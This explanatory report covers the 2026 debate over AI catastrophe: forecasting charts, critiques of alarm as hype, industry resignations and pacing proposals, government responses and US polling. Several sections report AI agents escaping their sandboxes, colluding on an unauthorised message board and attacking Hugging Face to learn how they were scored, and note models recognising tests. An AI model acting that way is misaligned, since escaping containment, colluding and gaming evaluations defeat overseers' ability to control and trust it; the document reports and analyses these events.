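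A bigger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how AI performs in their own research. One extrapolation put the 80 per cent horizon in September at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Critics objected that the index behind the extrapolation may not be the best one and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but such flaws would have to account for a very large gap.

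Other tests support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The staff did rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier models had been clearly below it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), researchers at METR, add in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

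### What climate scientists have that AI forecasters lack

Gore could show a rising line and also say what it would do. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and a standard approximation gives the extra energy, in watts per square metre, when its concentration rises from *C*₀ to *C*:

5.35 × ln(*C* / *C*₀).

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.7 more watts of heat per square metre. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that this would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. Scientists still disagree about the exact figure, but mostly within that range.

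Nobody has a formula for converting a time horizon into a number of lost jobs or a probability of catastrophe. A horizon of one month might mean that AI can replace most software engineers, or that engineers spend their days checking its work. The graph is good evidence that AI is improving fast, but the effects on society depend on how quickly AI is adopted and how well people can control it. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about both, and a steeper line on the graph wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

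Experts also disagree far more about AI than about climate change. Mark Lynas and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 99 per cent of peer-reviewed climate papers agreed that people were causing global warming. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, about two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of nearly 500 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

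Critics of the alarm often cite the second survey, but its question was about a method rather than a date. Someone who doubts that method could still expect AGI within ten years from one that nobody has invented yet. Bregman says that independent academics have been bringing their forecasts forward, and Grace's surveys support him. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than a similar group had estimated the year before. Both surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026, so experts' views may have shifted further since then.

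Such disagreement makes "denial" a poor word for doubts about AI catastrophe, because there is no established finding to deny. But the disagreement is a weak reason for complacency, since even a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would justify a lot of preparation.

The companies also behave very differently. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared ExxonMobil's private and public statements on climate change. About 80 per cent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but 81 per cent of the company's newspaper advertorials expressed doubt. AI companies, by contrast, often tell the public that their product could be catastrophic. Unlike climate sceptics, who could repeat what the oil industry was saying, AI sceptics have to contradict some of the most prominent people in the AI business.

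AI companies are less open about the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Newsroom America reports that the study put the acceleration at perhaps a factor of two, so the public heard an alarming estimate without most of the evidence behind it.

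### The case that the alarm is hype

Some critics find the companies' frankness suspicious. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses the industry of imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. Writing in October 2026, after a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off weeks of coverage, he was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where such claims come from, rather than assuming that people who build AI must know best. He argues that the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that the danger is part of the myth because only a genius could make something so dangerous.

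James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, explains what the companies gain from the alarm. If AI might destroy humanity, the people who understand it become its necessary guardians and can ask for money and trust. Meanwhile, the public debates a hypothetical machine instead of the algorithms that direct Amazon warehouse workers' every movement. O'Sullivan's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful duties on developers of very large models.

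The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a similar complaint about AGI. It says the promise of AGI attracts investment and can be used to excuse almost any expense or harm in the meantime. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so it is better to build the data centres and hope that AI solves it. The institute thinks warnings of extinction also help the industry, because they make flawed systems sound all-powerful and feed the idea of a race with China that America must win. It points to a Reagan-era programme, driven partly by fear of Japan, that spent a billion dollars of public money on ambitious AI and failed by its own standards.

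Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna develop the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They say that "boosters", who promise that AI will save the world, and "doomers", who fear that it will destroy the world, both assume the technology is immensely powerful and more or less inevitable. Bender and Hanna would rather ask whether a particular system works, who profits from it and whom it harms.

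The alarm can be exaggerated without anyone lying. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to join an AI company, and investors give more money to founders who share that expectation. A journalist who interviews the staff will find that nearly all of them sincerely believe it. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on how labour markets, governments and war work, and building language models doesn't make someone an expert on these.

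### Warnings from people with less to gain

The critics' account doesn't fit the history well, because the fear is older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, that we should eventually expect machines to take control. Ball himself mentions Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He could reply that the companies are exploiting a story that was already popular, and he does say that they draw on a long cultural history, but that would mean they have amplified the fear rather than imposed it.

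Some of today's warnings also come from people with little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball reports that in September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and Turing Award winner, has called for a slowdown. Both owe their fame to neural networks, so they might be inclined to think them important. But a slowdown would do nothing for their reputations, and it would cost an AI company a great deal of money.

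In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial, and then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms such as bias. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

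This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both at once. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time and staff and are the main target of O'Sullivan's complaint. After a briefing on superintelligence, a politician might care just as much about warehouse workers and still devote the year's one AI bill to superintelligence. However, O'Sullivan's American example no longer supports this complaint well. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing both the duties on large models and the passages on civil rights, so concern about extreme risks did not win at the expense of present harms.

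### Why a motive doesn't settle the matter

A speaker's interests affect how much their warning should change your estimate of a risk. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that 60 per cent of researchers at AI companies would warn you if the danger were real, but 50 per cent would do so even if it weren't, because of the kind of people who take such jobs. A warning from one of them multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, which raises your estimate only to about 12 per cent. If the figures for independent academics were 50 and 20 per cent, a warning from one of them would raise your estimate from 10 to about 22 per cent.

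The critics are therefore right to discount what companies say. But ignoring a warning entirely would only return the estimate to 10 per cent. It could fall below that only if people were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger than when there was. Bregman's opponents have motives too, since books and newsletters that debunk AI have an audience, and Bregman has an essay to promote. Judging the question by motives would discredit every side.

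The oil industry shows that a company's motives can be a misleading guide to whether its research is right. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists predicted how fast the planet would warm. Supran and colleagues checked the predictions in 2023 and found that most had been accurate. On average, they had predicted warming of about 0.2 degrees a decade. Exxon had good reason to want its scientists to be wrong, but anyone who dismissed their research because of who paid for it would have rejected some of the best forecasts of the time. Likewise, Anthropic's interest in seeming powerful doesn't show that METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is too high. Independent researchers would need to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted to find out whether it is.

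## The warnings of 2026 and what institutions did about them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from the closed environments they were working in and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. This was harder to dismiss as marketing than a forecast would have been. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring them.

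OpenAI had failed to notice the message board for months, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI. Many of the agents were still in training when they joined in, so the danger arose before testing or release. The damage was limited, and the agents' aim was closer to cheating in an exam than to seizing power, but hundreds of them had worked together to attack a company without being told to attack it.

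The same month, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They left open when to use those tools and, unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, did not ask anyone to stop. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed system of this kind could make things worse.

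### A resignation and a plan

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he also warned that some people who work on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

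*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. His colleagues could see the hazards, but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not make that choice by themselves.

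The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence than the percentage that got the headlines. He runs the work he was describing, whereas the percentage was a personal estimate of something nobody knows how to calculate. The remark is also hard to explain as advertising, because a company might gain from seeming to have built something dangerous, but not from admitting that it doesn't know how to make the next version safe.

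Stanciuc thinks the people involved are trapped rather than hypocritical, since they all seem to believe in the danger but don't believe that stopping unilaterally would help. If so, Cohen's allowance for bystanders who can do nothing useful might excuse them.

On 12 September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed limiting how fast advanced AI models improved. In June he had asked for mandatory government testing of these models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He gave two reasons for going further. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its successors. He also argued that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a devoted collective, so a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

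His second reason is based on an event that outsiders have investigated. The first is less certain, because Google DeepMind reported a month later that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
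2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to verify it.

He stressed that pacing would not mean halting, and that progress would "still seem fast".

The second step can gain only a little time without the third. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei concedes democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If the lead is six months, American companies could spend a total of six extra months on safety before Chinese companies caught up. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". To get that, the United States would need either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which is one reason he also wants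 stricter controls on selling chips to China.

### The replies

Three of Amodei's rivals agreed with his essay within nine hours of its publication. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" after about an hour, Sam Altman agreed at lunchtime, and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do.

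Other industry leaders disagreed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, had dismissed the risks as overblown.

Politicians were quicker to express alarm than to propose anything specific. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted to stop data centre construction, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Axios, Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent supporter of outpacing China in AI, described the risks as "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. But House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that America would lose that race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. He wanted the companies to lead on safety, as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported.

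President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes his main argument, which was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The question works against him, because if companies almost never ask for rules that would ruin them, either these companies are unusually worried or the rules wouldn't ruin them.

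David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, preferred the second explanation. He suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and he pointed out that they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He also admitted he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

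This is a fair challenge to anyone who says they are trapped. A company can delay its own model without a treaty, as OpenAI soon did. But Sacks's advice works only for a company that can tolerate falling behind. The most cautious company would lose customers and researchers to its competitors, and a less cautious one would still build the dangerous model.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American containment strategy, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

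On 29 September Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

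Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the "constitution" only "a start", while Sacks treated it as settled. The same day, OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products. Leaked documents for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

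### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views, though better-known people had already said most of what he said. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and X counted 6.1 million views of his post. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril", and his warning got about 1 million views in two days.

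*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that the moment drew so much attention because people already resented AI companies over their electricity bills and were ready to believe the worst of them. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone had an opinion about data centres. Public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, and in the first three months of the year local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about 130 billion dollars. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

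This probably explains part of the difference, but it doesn't fully fit the three posts. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet his post got about a sixth as many views as Leike's, which appeared when there was almost no opposition to data centres. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, AI agents had also broken into another company, and more than a thousand insiders had asked for the means to slow down. Then Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Three posts are too few to determine how much each of these contributed.

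Lichtenberg also offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen without any new evidence, and it can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one.

A related idea, the information cascade, shows why a huge following can contain very little evidence. Suppose people decide one after another whether to endorse a warning. Each starts with even odds that it is true and has a private impression that is right two times in three, so a favourable impression doubles the odds. The first two people both have favourable impressions and endorse the warning. Anyone who hears them should now put the odds at

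2 × 2 = 4 to 1.

Even if the third person's own impression is unfavourable, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so this person endorses the warning too. Everyone afterwards is in the same position. After a million endorsements, the odds are still only 4 to 1, because nobody after the second person revealed anything about their own impression. Ten people who judged independently and all agreed would have justified odds of 1,024 to 1.

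Critics of the alarm can rightly use this to discount Coxon's 100 million views, but calm can spread in the same way. If the first two people to see a warning are unimpressed and dismiss it, everyone after them dismisses it too, whatever they privately think. The years when most people ignored Hinton and Leike are therefore no better as evidence than the attention Coxon received in a week.

In both cases it makes sense to look for people with their own information. Hubinger had it, and so did Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their agreement counts for more than another ten million views, but less than it would if they had worked at different companies and seen different evidence.

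### What the companies changed

OpenAI had begun to slow some of its work before Coxon resigned. In August it said its upcoming Astra model might have a "critical" level of hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. It paused some training for two weeks while it improved its security, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Bilge notes that in the same month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed such dangers. OpenAI denied the report.

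A second pause came after a research model gained limited access to the internet. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). OpenAI has since resumed this work, but it now trains its frontier models with no live connection to the internet and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

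In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is the clearest case of a company putting safety first to its own disadvantage. The setback was modest, though, since the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

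Anthropic and OpenAI also brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access like that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In mid-November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

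Dave Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, expected little from such arrangements. In September Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He compares Amodei's plan to the relationship between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

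Karpf's main reason is money. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around 400,000 dollars a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that pay, will eventually apply to join the company. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, Anthropic's investors will have to fund their salaries.

The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have published only partly address this. An evaluator whom the company cannot veto has more independence than an apprentice. But in October Anthropic had already removed from a report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and no law requires either company to keep the evaluators if they become a nuisance.

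Karpf seems less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei has asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Karpf makes a better point when he says that rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic less than its competitors. Sacks makes almost the same complaint from the other side of politics, but he concludes that companies should act on their own. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, to be much more aggressive.

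Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 the same month. AI agents spread to ordinary users. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to people who pay 20 dollars a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots can send email and spend money through any accounts their owner connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

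None of this strictly breaks a promise. Amodei said that progress would still seem fast, and Altman said only that it should be "slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But outsiders can't observe how fast the company would otherwise have gone, so they can't tell from the number of products it releases whether it is pacing itself. Berkowitz raised this difficulty the day after Amodei's essay, wondering whether the companies would even agree on what "slow" meant. A promise to pace means little until somebody states a limit in advance and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it.

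### What governments did

The White House can act fast when it chooses. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round the models' safeguards against hacking. It had to use export-control law, since America had no law specific to AI safety. After the summer's events, the administration chose the voluntary accord instead. It has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomes this. The hotline does not limit what anyone builds, but it is more cooperation than people expected after September's exchanges.

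Congress has passed nothing comparable to what the companies' own leaders asked for. In mid-September, congressional leaders agreed that something should be done but had no firm plans, according to Garekar. This resembles implicatory denial, in which people accept a danger but do nothing about it, although a divided legislature can also fail to act when most of its members want to. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation was still largely stalled by 30 November.

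Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders have called for a bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so any law will need either his consent or the votes of many Republicans. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes this will produce light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

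On 30 November, Amodei offered Congress an outline for a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

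The outline contains two proposals that are hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, records that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from being sued. A company writing convenient rules for itself would probably ask for the opposite. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly, though Mowshowitz agrees with both proposals.

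California's government is the only one to have gone to court so far. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The case is less than three weeks old, but unlike the accord, it could end in an order that OpenAI has to obey.

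Lawsuits can make companies more careful without any new law, but a company worth 2 trillion dollars can't pay for 10 trillion dollars of damage. If it thinks only of its own money, it will treat that disaster as a 2 trillion dollar loss and spend too little on preventing it. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore a better remedy for incidents like the one in July than for the catastrophe that Hubinger had in mind.

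### Too little or too much

ControlAI thinks measures like these are far too weak. Bilge's article predates Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan, but its argument applies to any plan that relies on testing. To test an agent properly, a company has to run it and give it access to a computer. If the agent is capable enough to escape, the test itself is dangerous. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one.

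Some arithmetic shows how serious the last problem is. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that it will get through 1,000 tests without a single failure is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90 per cent.

The company would probably conclude that the agent was safe. If customers then gave it a million tasks, it would do something dangerous about 100 times. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, so the real number may be higher.

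The argument is strong against relying on tests before release, and the agents that joined the attack during training are evidence for it. It is weaker against having evaluators watch the training as well, as Amodei proposed three weeks later. Such evaluators could at least have noticed the message board sooner. But watching the training does not make an agent safe either, and carefully supervising how a superintelligence is built won't be enough if nobody knows how to control it.

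Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy, which is to lead the industry and induce others to copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the race. That acceleration might be justified if Anthropic's practices were adequate, but Mowshowitz thinks they are "still woefully inadequate", so competitors who copied them would move faster without becoming safe.

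People who think the reaction was excessive can also point to July. The agents did little harm, the company stopped them, and the public learned what had happened. They think a government that slowed American AI in response would give up a real advantage over China to prevent something that might never happen. Trump expressed this view poorly with the word "hoax", because the break-in did happen, and Johnson expressed it better by calling for "steady hands".

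The risk of losing America's lead is a reasonable objection to a long halt, but not to most of what has changed. Better security, a hotline, a few dozen outside evaluators at most and a model shelved until its successor was ready have barely reduced that lead. Those who call the response hysterical are mainly objecting to proposals that nobody has enacted, such as Sanders's.

### Whether anything served as an alarm

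Yudkowsky claims that AGI will have no fire alarm. On a fair reading, he would be wrong if one event led most leading researchers to say AGI is near and the American and Chinese governments then both took burdensome precautions within a year.

The first half has come close to happening. The chief scientists of several leading companies have signed a statement about the automation of AI research, although it doesn't quite declare that AGI is near, and they were responding to a trend as much as to the break-in. The second half has not happened. The two governments have a hotline, and the companies in the United States have a one-page accord. If the year runs from the attack on Hugging Face, a little more than seven months remain.

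Yudkowsky's explanation of why people hesitate has proved more accurate than his prediction, taken literally. Altman, Musk and Hassabis can hardly have formed their views of AI risk in the nine hours after Amodei published. They seem to have been waiting for somebody else to act first, like people in a smoke-filled room. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that he had signed the July statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge", which is what Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm does. So there was a fire alarm of a sort, and insiders deliberately helped to create it.

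The warnings of 2026 got people to speak, but most of them carried on as before. Grace's account of real fires helps explain this. She found that people who ignore a fire alarm will leave quickly when someone in authority tells them to. In September, the person with the most authority told them there was no emergency. The companies took the precautions that each could take alone and otherwise kept competing.

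The sequence is also closer to the stepwise rise in concern that Grace expected than to a burst of worry that fades. In June Amodei wanted testing, and by November he wanted a speed limit. The evaluators started work after Coxon had left the headlines. These steps are small and recent, and the companies could reverse most of them within a week. They will be more convincing if they last through a quiet year, or through a quarter in which a rival without evaluators takes the lead.

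## What Americans say about AI risk and what they rank first

Pollsters asked thousands of Americans about AI in September and October 2026, before the midterm elections on 3 November. Most respondents were worried about AI, but far fewer ranked it among the issues that would decide their vote.

### What people told pollsters in September

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted from 24 to 27 September. Seventy-three per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38 per cent of the whole sample were very concerned. Eighty-six per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed the idea.

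When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. The 73 per cent therefore shouldn't be read as agreement with Coxon or Hubinger, whose main fear is that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence. Some of those people may have been thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot.

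Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for POLITICO from 13 to 15 September, within a week of Coxon's resignation. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. About half thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings meant them, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, so Ball's view of the alarm is a minority one among the public. But people can think someone is sincere without trusting them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

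AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, with the share at 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), published on 18 September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were hopeful about scientific advances and afraid for jobs.

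People in other countries are often less worried than Americans. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned, 16 per cent were more excited and 42 per cent felt both equally. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Pew asked about daily life, not extinction, and did so before the events of 2026. Still, the American figures come from one of the most worried countries it surveyed, so they may not show how complacent society is elsewhere.

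### What the warnings changed

The few earlier poll results suggest that most of this concern predated the September warnings. In September, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent expected more good. Quinnipiac got almost the same result when it asked the question in March, before the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. This is an imperfect test, because a person might expect AI to be pleasant to live with until it became dangerous.

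Fear for humanity's survival is not new either. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. POLITICO's 63 per cent is almost identical. The two questions differed, so a change of several points could have gone unnoticed, but if a large number of Americans had first come to fear this in September, the gap would probably be bigger.

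Neither political party gained much from the month's arguments. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found in July that 22 per cent of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23 per cent with the Republicans and 51 per cent with neither. On each of the other eleven issues, at most 33 per cent chose neither. In late September AP-NORC asked a slightly different question, about which party would do a better job of handling AI. The Democrats were chosen by 23 per cent and the Republicans by 21 per cent, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

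### How the question affects the answer

In all these polls, the pollsters raised the subject of AI. Alfour complained early in 2026 that most people knew nothing about the danger of extinction. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent result doesn't refute that, because its question mentioned the danger when asking how people felt about it. People will also answer questions on subjects they have never considered. In a 1980 experiment, George Bishop and colleagues asked people whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion, although there was no such law.

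Quinnipiac's wording was also easy to agree with. Someone who saw a one in a thousand chance that AI would kill everyone could still be very concerned that it "could potentially" do so. POLITICO's respondents had to judge the size of the risk, but they did so in words, and people may use "moderate" and "significant" to describe the same level of risk.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In the POLITICO poll, 48 per cent said that AI was good enough already and that companies should pause development, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac polled Americans within the same fortnight but offered four options. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Roughly three-quarters of Americans probably want AI to advance more slowly, and support for a complete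 stop seems to depend on whether the poll offers a milder option.

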